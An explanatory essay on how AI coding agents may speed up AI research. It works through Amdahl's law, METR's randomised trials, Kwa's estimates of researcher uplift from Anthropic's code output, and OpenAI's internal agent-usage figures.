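# How faster coding could speed up AI progress

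## What AI progress is made of, and where coding enters

AI companies improve their models largely by trial and error. Staff think of a change to the way a model learns, write code to test it, run the test on expensive chips, and keep the change if it helps. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input, now do much of this programming. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to company figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026).

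Code is one ingredient of a better model, and the value of more code depends on how much there is of the other ingredients. Faster coding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models now improve several times faster.

### The inputs

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the long computation that uses data to set the weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for better training methods from the training itself. People and AI systems do the searching, and they need computing power ("compute") to test their ideas. A company then combines its best methods with data and much more compute to train a new model.

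AI progress has five inputs. Human labour is the work of researchers and engineers. AI labour is the research work that existing models do, which also uses compute because models run on chips. Experiment compute is the computing power for test runs that show which ideas work, while training compute is used to train a model that people will use. Data is what the model learns from.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development (R&D) in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a public product. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are around a third of the cost of training models.

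Much of the work on data is coding. Developers write filters for web text, programs that generate synthetic text, and practice environments in which a model attempts a task and gets an automatic score.

### Algorithmic efficiency and capability

Better methods let a company reach the same result with less training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 did fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so algorithmic efficiency by this measure rose 700-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

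That figure covers one modest skill. A newsletter essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, guesses that efficiency across all of training rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It also suggests that "algorithmic" is a bit of a misnomer, because much of the gain probably comes from better data. Researchers often multiply the gain in efficiency by the training compute and call the product effective compute, so doubling both quadruples effective compute.

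One measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Anthropic has its own version. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear account of how the two differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long multi-step tasks and Epoch's gives more to mathematics. A company's progress could therefore speed up more on one index than on the other.

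### One idea, from hypothesis to training run

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if the team removed repetitive web pages from its training text. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four activities in an AI research project, and the first four steps below follow them. The last two steps lead from a promising result to a new model.

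1. Choosing the idea. The researcher reads, talks to colleagues, remembers what failed last year and decides that the filter deserves chips ahead of a dozen other proposals. This involves hardly any code. It calls for research taste: skill in choosing which experiments are worth running and in reading their results.

2. Designing the experiment. Somebody writes the filter, makes one dataset with it and one without, adapts a training script and hunts for bugs. Nearly all of this is writing and debugging code.

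3. Running it. Two small models train, one on each dataset. Starting a small run can be as simple as running the code. For a large one, staff have to spread the work over many machines and watch for failures. People's share of the work is running and debugging code, but most of the waiting is for chips.

4. Reading the results. Plotting the two learning curves is coding. Deciding whether the gap between them is real, and whether it would survive in a bigger model, is taste again.

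5. Repeating the test at a larger scale. This takes little new code and a lot of compute. The Epoch essay shows why teams bother: in one study the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A small test can badly misjudge an idea's worth.

6. Putting the filter into the training run. Engineers rewrite the experimental version so that it works reliably on the full dataset, check that it does not clash with other changes, and review it. This is coding once more, with much higher stakes, because an undetected bug could spoil a run that lasts three months or longer.

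Coding agents can already do more than write code. Willison (2026) quotes Karel D'Oosterlinck, an OpenAI researcher, on using the company's agent, Codex, to set up a one-off experiment in code he does not know well. He says Codex reads the relevant internal discussions, fetches colleagues' experimental versions of the code, sets up the experiment and picks many of its hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). Picking settings is a small research decision, so coding and judgement overlap more than the list suggests. Still, even if an agent writes the filter in ten minutes instead of a day, the two small models take just as long to train.

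### From faster coding to faster progress

Four quantities connect a coding agent to a better model:

coding speed-up → researcher uplift → pace of research → pace of AI progress

The coding speed-up is how many times faster people finish a given programming task with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. The pace of research is the rate at which the whole organisation, including its chips, finds improvements. The pace of AI progress is how fast the capabilities of new models grow, compared with an earlier period. The figures usually get smaller from the first of these measures to the last, but people quote them as if they were interchangeable.

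An example from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows the first loss. An engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests (packaged changes to a codebase). AI doubles the speed of writing pull requests but doesn't speed up the documents. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still works eight hours and writes eight pull requests, the day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is somewhere between these figures, well short of a doubling, and depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth.

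If coding takes a share β of the time in the old workload and becomes g times as fast, the whole workload becomes 1/(1 − β + β/g) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. If β is one half, even instant coding would only double the speed of that workload.

People do change what they work on, though, and this inflates estimates. When a task starts to take almost no time, staff do things they would never have spent hours on, which METR's researchers call "Cadillac tasks". The time saved on such a task looks enormous, but its value may be slight. An earlier analysis of coding-agent transcripts (METR, 2026) also warned that a tenfold time saving on the tasks people do with AI probably does not mean ten times as much value.

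Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) has tried to work through most of the chain with real data. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that research output is the product of code and non-code work, each raised to the power of its share of time (economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function). Researcher uplift is then 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.83. To convert this into the pace of research, he uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which labour is raised to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, research speeds up by a factor of 2.83 to the power 0.55, or about 1.8.

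The eightfold increase measures code output rather than coding speed, and people may have changed how long they spend coding. In Kwa's model, if code and other work are poor substitutes, the increase implies that coding became 23 times faster per hour and shrank to 17% of the working day. If they are good substitutes, coding became only about four times faster and takes up nearly the whole day. AI also tends to write longer code for the same function. Kwa's rough central estimate, from an early-2025 experiment, is that the code is 1.83 times longer, which would cut the eightfold increase to 4.4 and researcher uplift to about two. His own central guess for the uplift is 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush doubts that so much can be inferred from a single metric, and thinks the real increase in useful code could be nearer 2.5 than 8. The exact values are therefore uncertain, but their order by size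 is more certain, because coding fills only part of a researcher's day and labour is only part of research.

Kwa's uplift is also "serial", meaning it is equivalent to everyone working 2.8 times faster. Hiring 2.8 times as many people would help less, because they duplicate each other's work and some tasks have to wait for others. This difference is called the parallelisation penalty, and it also applies to agents working in parallel.

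New models improve partly because methods and data get better and partly because companies train them with more compute. Faster research speeds up only the improvements in methods and data. Suppose those improvements triple efficiency every year and training compute also triples, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If research ran 1.8 times as fast, efficiency would grow sevenfold a year instead, and effective compute would grow about 21-fold. If every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability, AI progress would then run 1.4 times as fast as before. If efficiency instead starts out growing tenfold a year, as Epoch guesses, progress would run about 1.5 times as fast. These estimates leave out that good ideas get harder to find, which would lower them, and that better models speed up research in turn, which would raise them.

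Estimated gains in staff productivity can be far larger than measured gains in AI progress. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while scores on Anthropic's capability index grew 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the staff's answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

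### Three channels

Faster coding can help at more than one point in this chain, most obviously by saving researchers time. If the filter and its test take an hour to write instead of a week, the researcher can spend the saved time thinking, reading results more carefully, or running experiments that weren't worth programming before. How much this helps depends on how much of the researcher's day went to coding, and on whether the extra experiments are any good.

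Coding also produces the program that defines the model, the systems that spread training over thousands of chips, and the kernels, which are short programs that tell a chip how to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers who finish this work sooner can start training sooner. A faster kernel lets the same chips do more, so coding can increase the effective supply of compute as well as save labour.

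Faster coding could also change how many people do AI research and who they are. When testing an idea no longer requires strong programming skills, a mathematician or a biologist can try one without an engineer's help, and more people may move into the field. Companies may hire more staff because each one achieves more, or fewer because agents do what junior engineers used to do. The parallelisation penalty matters most for this channel because it changes the number of researchers.

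### Where the question came from

In 1965, long before AI coding tools existed, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In his account, the process could start only once a machine was cleverer than any person. Cunningham and colleagues answer that an explosion need not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or if some other input runs short.

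The first code-writing models made a more modest version plausible. In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a language model it had trained further on billions of lines of public code, and GitHub launched Copilot, an autocomplete tool for programmers that used Codex. In *Economic Impacts Research Agenda*, a plan for research at OpenAI, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) noted that Codex wrote correct code for 28.8% of a sample of test problems, and proposed studying how such models would affect workers, firms and the economy.

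People on internet forums were already discussing AI research itself. Michaël Trazzi wrote in *The Codex Skeptic FAQ* (2021) that code models made the engineers who build them slightly more productive. In the discussion below the post, he added that cleaning data, training models and changing the architecture would each go a tiny bit faster, which covers the first two channels.

His follow-up, *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* (2022), illustrates the loop with a numerical example. If Copilot completes 1% of lines correctly, developers become about 1% more productive, so the next Copilot arrives a little sooner and completes more. The combined system of humans and AI improves without any machine having to redesign itself. One reader objected that the loop works only if the next version takes less than 1% more effort to develop, whereas most programming has diminishing returns. Trazzi replied,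 among other things, that better performance draws more people into the field, and everyone can then use the research they publish. This is an early form of the third channel. Another reader cited Amdahl's law, arguing that humans would still limit the overall speed. Trazzi's intuition was that big companies were shorter of machine-learning talent than of capital.

These forum arguments could not settle how strong the loop was, but economists already had tools for that question. In 2017, Aghion and colleagues had worked out when automation could make economic growth accelerate. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson published a compute-centred framework that Cunningham and colleagues count as an early formal model of AI "takeoff", the transition from AI that helps with some work to AI that far outperforms people.

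## How much faster coding has become

The clearest way to measure how much AI speeds up coding is to randomly choose which real programming tasks people may use AI for, then compare the times. METR ran such a trial in early 2025, and developers were slower with AI. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from counts of what people produce, which are harder to interpret.

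### METR's two trials

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took two hours on average. The researchers randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

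The developers wrote down each task before the draw, so AI could not improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting one job into several, as it can in studies that count output.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so the coding speed-up was about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Machine learning experts had predicted a time saving of 38%, and economics experts 39%.

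Those tools are long out of date, and the setting was hard for AI because the developers knew their code very well and the projects had strict quality standards. In earlier experiments on small artificial tasks, programmers were 21% to 56% faster with AI. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured still matters, though, because many later estimates rely on people's own impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work, while METR's staff, who knew of the gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

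METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together, they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. In results published in February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include zero effect.

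METR considers these estimates unreliable. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid them for tasks of their own choosing. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. All of this removes the cases where AI helps most, so the true speed-up is probably larger than measured. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

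Agents made it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer who hands a task to an agent often works on something unrelated while the agent runs. If the agent runs for 50 minutes and the developer spends 10 minutes on instructions and checks, the task takes either 10 minutes or an hour, depending on whether the agent's time is counted. When several agents run at once, the elapsed times of their tasks can add up to more than the working day.

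METR has considered shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

### Estimating the hours behind finished code

One way around the missing comparison is to estimate how long finished code would have taken to write by hand. Epoch AI did this for the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using pull requests from April 2025 to mid-June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how many hours each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate for each pull request and added up the hours per day for each of 41 core contributors.

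In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these contributor-days contained at least 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The share with at least 12 hours rose from 14.9% to 25.1%. Nearly all the growth came in 2026. Both shares were lower in the second half of 2025 than in the first quarter covered by the data, though that quarter had only 101 contributor-days.

For an engineer who spends eight hours on the repository, 24 hours of output would mean a threefold speed-up, and 12 hours would mean a 1.5-fold one. On three days in four, output was still below 12 hours. These figures don't give an average speed-up, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the engineers worked on this code. The AI judges' estimates are also imprecise. On the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the figures as only an upper bound on time saved,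 since without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler.

### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the same people before and after they started using AI. They worked at a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within twelve months. Staff could use commercial coding tools, mainly Cursor and Claude Code, without limit. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

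Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. But that increase also includes the effects of other changes at the company. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate from this method, called difference-in-differences, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

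The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%. The evidence for both figures is weak, and both methods tend to understate a gain that grows over time. The company is also close to a best case, since its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

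The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. In repositories created since 2022, developers produced 44% more pull requests after adopting AI, compared with only 12% more in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which people worked on large, mature projects.

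### From code to released software

A merged pull request may still be far from anything people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the process further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people whose AI use went undetected.

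The study covered autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The table gives the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a small recorded change to the code, and a release is a packaged version of a program.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents on their own | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
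| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3× |

The last column is a rough total. It adds up effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately for people who adopted the tools in different years.

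The averages also hide large differences between developers. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. Full-time engineers at an AI company probably resemble the most active quarter. Some of the measured gain may come from people adopting a tool just as they begin a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. That increase is much smaller than the one for coding agents, and Docker itself may have caused part of it.

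In their account, the drop from code to releases happens because people still have to do the later steps. They express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below one, the scarcer input increasingly limits total output. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the code that arrives at each stage and the human effort there. The exact value deserves little weight because they obtained it by fitting a simplified model to the autocomplete results alone. Agents raised pull requests by more than this model predicts, which suggests that agents already help with some of the later steps.

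Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps aren't much good, or people need time to discover them. Part of the delay before release is mechanical work that AI still does badly, as Demirer explains in an article by Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

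### Why lines, hours and value diverge

Suppose an engineer would need eight hours to write a program for browsing experiment results, and the program would save only one hour of work. It isn't worth writing by hand, but it is worth having an agent write it if that takes only 15 minutes of the engineer's attention. The line count then goes up by several hundred, and an estimate based on the finished code would show nearly eight hours saved, when the actual gain is 45 minutes.

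Kwa describes the results of such "Cadillac tasks" as "barely useful code". His examples from METR include building a web page for viewing long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such code still has some value, because a task that AI makes 25 times faster is worth doing only if its value per hour of hand-coding is at least a twenty-fifth that of ordinary code.

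People disagree about how much of the new code has little value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because they would generate a lot of very low-value code. One reader objected that developers remain responsible for what they put into the shared codebase, so the quality of that code would have to fall a long way for the guess to be right. Data from the firm that He and colleagues studied give this objection some support, since features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. But these counts don't measure what the features were worth, and the little-used apps suggest that plenty of finished software has hardly any value.

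Code also has to pass review, which takes time even when the code works. Normally, another engineer reads it before it joins the main codebase. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the agent-written pull requests that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others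 of similar size.

Evidence on whether quality suffers is mixed. Engineers at this company didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, but that measure misses defects that surface later or are patched rather than undone. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking engineering work. Their individual output gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output did. Repairs take up some of the time that AI saved, and they can also raise the output count, because each bug fix counts as a pull request.

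### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code. Neither number measures speed, because an agent could write most of the code without anyone finishing their work sooner.

Output per engineer is more informative. Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in lines of code merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. (Other passages give the baseline as 2021–2024 or 2021–2025. The figure was flat until the end of 2024, so it matters little whether the baseline is 2024 or 2021–2024.) Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. It adds that it doesn't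 reward staff for writing more lines, and that many of them now judge Claude's code to be about as good as human code. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change first.

Kwa's simplest formula turns this eightfold increase into a researcher uplift of 2.83. His more general argument also allows for researchers changing how they spend their day:

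1. Research output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussion. Before AI, each took half the day.
2. AI makes coding g times as fast per hour and doesn't speed up the rest.
3. Researchers then divide their time so as to get the most research done. If code and other work are poor substitutes, meaning that the elasticity σ is below one, they spend less of the day coding, because the other work now holds them back. If σ is above one, they spend more of the day coding. At exactly one, the split stays the same.
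4. The growth in code output, M, is g multiplied by the change in the share of time spent coding. With the best division of time, M = g^σ / (½g^(σ−1) + ½).
5. Researcher uplift is U = (½g^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)). At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of g.
6. M is known to be 8. For any assumed σ, the equation in step 4 gives g, and the one in step 5 then gives U.

Kwa's results are as follows.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up g | Share of day spent coding | Researcher uplift U |
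|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The coding speed-up varies enormously, but the uplift hardly changes. People would have produced more than eight times as much code if coding had become much faster and extra code were very valuable, and less than that if coding were only a little faster and extra code had little value. An eightfold increase therefore requires either a large speed-up and a low value of extra code, or a small speed-up and a high value, and the two combinations lead to similar uplifts.

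The results are so close partly by coincidence. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on uplift depends on −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and 8 is close to that.

Kwa's estimate depends more on his assumption that coding used to take half the working day. He chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. At σ = 1, the uplift is 8 raised to the power of the share of the day coding used to take, so it would be 2 if that share were a third and about 1.7 if it were a quarter. His estimate would rise to 3.2 if AI also made the remaining work 1.3 times as fast.

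He also tests a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than code where mistakes are costly. If coding time was previously split evenly between the two, an eightfold increase in lines would mean that low-stakes code became 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, giving an uplift of 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the mixtures he finds plausible.

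The weakest assumption is that eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. Kwa thinks wordier code can explain only part of the rise. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then climbed to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. He doubts that the newer models are much wordier. But the rise could still include a growing amount of barely useful code. If useful code increased only 2.5-fold, as his colleague Rush suspects, the uplift would be about 1.6 at σ = 1. The result would then also vary with σ, from about 1.5 at σ = 2 to 1.7 at σ = 0.5.

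Lines of code can grow much faster than finished work. Among the GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied, agents working alongside people raised the number of lines 8.4-fold, almost the same factor as at Anthropic, but commits only doubled and releases rose by a fifth. If Anthropic's useful code had only doubled too, Kwa's formula would give an uplift of about 1.45. These results can't simply be applied to a company of full-time engineers, because the study covered open-source developers, many of whom wrote little code before.

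The estimated elasticities conflict too. Kwa dismisses values below 0.5 because they imply an implausibly large coding speed-up. At the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, his equations would require coding to be about 270 times as fast. Perhaps coding and thinking can replace each other more easily in research than successive stages can in software production. Or much of the extra code may add little. A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that his lower limit on the elasticity holds only if researchers don't waste effort on useless code, and Kwa accepts that people may write more code than they should because coding with AI is fun.

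An uplift above two at Anthropic is therefore plausible, especially if AI also helps with work other than coding. But the line count alone is consistent with an uplift of anywhere from about 1.5 to 3. Kwa suggests that Anthropic could narrow this range by measuring how its researchers now divide their time. If they still spend about half the day coding, σ is close to one, and the main remaining uncertainty is how much of the new code is useful.

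## Research code and researchers' time

When coding agents write experiment scripts, prepare data, fix bugs and monitor training runs, a researcher can finish more experiments or spend longer choosing them. Agents also create work, because somebody has to check their output.

### Amdahl's law in a researcher's week

Amdahl's law dates from 1967 and originally described how the part of a program that has to run step by step limits the gain from adding processors to a computer. In the same way, the work researchers do other than coding limits how much they gain from faster coding.

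In a 40-hour week, a researcher might spend 16 hours (40%) coding and the other 24 reading, planning, discussing and interpreting results. If coding became 5 times faster, it would take 3.2 hours and the week's work would take 27.2, making the whole job 1.47 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 24 hours of work would remain, so the whole job could be at most 1.67 times faster.

The maximum speed-up depends heavily on the job. This table shows how much faster the whole job gets for people who spend different shares of their time coding.

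| Share of the job spent coding | Coding 5 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

For the researcher in the example, increasing the coding speedup from 5 times to 10 times adds little. Doing the other 24 hours of work 1.25 times as fast would help more. Combined with the fivefold coding speedup, it would make the whole job 1.79 times as fast, which is more than instant coding alone could achieve. An agent that also helps a little with reading and analysis can therefore save more time than one that only writes code, however quickly.

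The fivefold gain frees 12.8 hours of this researcher's week. The researcher could use them to complete 1.47 times as many projects of the same kind, or keep the same number of projects and raise the time for thinking and reading from 24 hours to nearly 37. The second choice makes more sense when chips are scarce, because extra experiments would have to wait.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law, used this way, assumes the researcher does one thing at a time. Agents run in the background, often several at once, so the speed-up depends on how much of the researcher's attention they need. If the 16 hours of coding shrink to one hour of giving instructions and answering questions, the week's work takes 25 hours of human time and the speed-up is 1.6. Adding more agents brings the speed-up closer to the ceiling of 1.67 but doesn't raise the ceiling, because every project still needs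 its share of the other 24 hours. Running agents in parallel also brings the parallelisation penalty, and the researcher loses time switching between projects.

The limit on the speedup rises if people change how they do research. Suppose a team has ten ideas for how fast a model should learn at each stage of training. When every test took a day to program, the team would argue about which two were worth trying. Now an agent can program all ten, and the team can choose based on the results, using more code and computing power in place of some of its thinking.

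Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs code and thinking in fixed proportions, so neither can replace the other. In the formula that Kwa used for Anthropic, each can partly replace the other. If the researcher in the example still codes for 16 hours a week but produces five times as much code, research output rises by a factor of 5 to the power 0.4, or 1.9, which is above the ceiling implied by Amdahl's law. The gain is real only if the extra code is useful and there are enough chips to run it.

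Time spent reviewing an agent's code reduces the speed-up. If review takes a quarter as long as writing the code by hand used to take, it adds four hours to the example week and the speed-up falls from 1.47 to 1.28. If review takes half as long, the speed-up is 1.14, and at 80% there is no speed-up.

Research results can be harder to check than ordinary software. A program that crashes is clearly wrong, but a script that accidentally trains on the test questions runs without errors and scores well. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and several US national laboratories assessed 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). They also pointed to the limits of checking only the final manuscript. Researchers who have to check the code and data before they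 can trust a result lose some of the time that the agent saved.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI published two sets of internal figures on this channel in 2026: *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. OpenAI sells the agents in question, and it describes its measurements as preliminary. It uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

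Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Calendar days include weekends, so if researchers work five days a week, the October figure is about eight per working day, and agent time per researcher more than doubled in roughly two months.

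By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Use varies widely among researchers. At the list prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's agents cost over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, they cost over $7,000 a day in mid-August and $23,000 in October.

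The ratio of 3.1 measures how long the agents ran, though it may sound like three additional researchers for every person, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the ratio as one that finishes a useful experiment in the same time, and several agents may be trying the same thing.

Counts of experiments come closer to measuring output. The number per active experimenter rose during 2026 and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Codex use also grew over this period, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute did too, by a great deal. More compute would have allowed more experiments even without agents, so the counts don't show how much of the increase came from faster coding. They also don't show whether the extra experiments were worth running. The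 Free Press Journal reported that the amount of code per active contributor rose several-fold compared with the years before 2025, but low-value code may inflate that count, as it may Anthropic's.

Researchers at OpenAI seem to ask other teams for help less often when internal systems fail, a change that is easy to miss in a count of code or experiments. Posts in one of the main support channels have fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Several teams saw attendance at their regular office hours decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them to work on improving its systems instead.

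When a researcher asks an agent instead of a specialist, the researcher no longer waits for an answer and the specialist no longer has to stop work to give one. Applying Amdahl's law to one person's week would count the researcher's shorter wait but not the specialist's saved time. The decline in questions to specialists is consistent with other evidence that agents are good at this work, including a steep rise in their use for technical help, but the decline alone can't show that researchers now get better answers.

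### Which tasks agents can finish

The November figures show how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

A rough calculation shows how an agent's success rate affects researchers' time. Suppose a three-hour task takes 15 minutes to explain to an agent and 20 minutes to check, and the researcher does it by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the researcher spends an average of 174 minutes per task, only slightly less than the 180 it would take without AI. At 46%, the average falls to 132 minutes, which makes the researcher 1.36 times as fast. An agent that fails half the time can therefore still save time, as long as failures are easy to spot. In practice, a failed attempt often contains something usable,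 and a person can step in partway through. From roughly February to July, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Success also depends on the kind of work:

| Kind of task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
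| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

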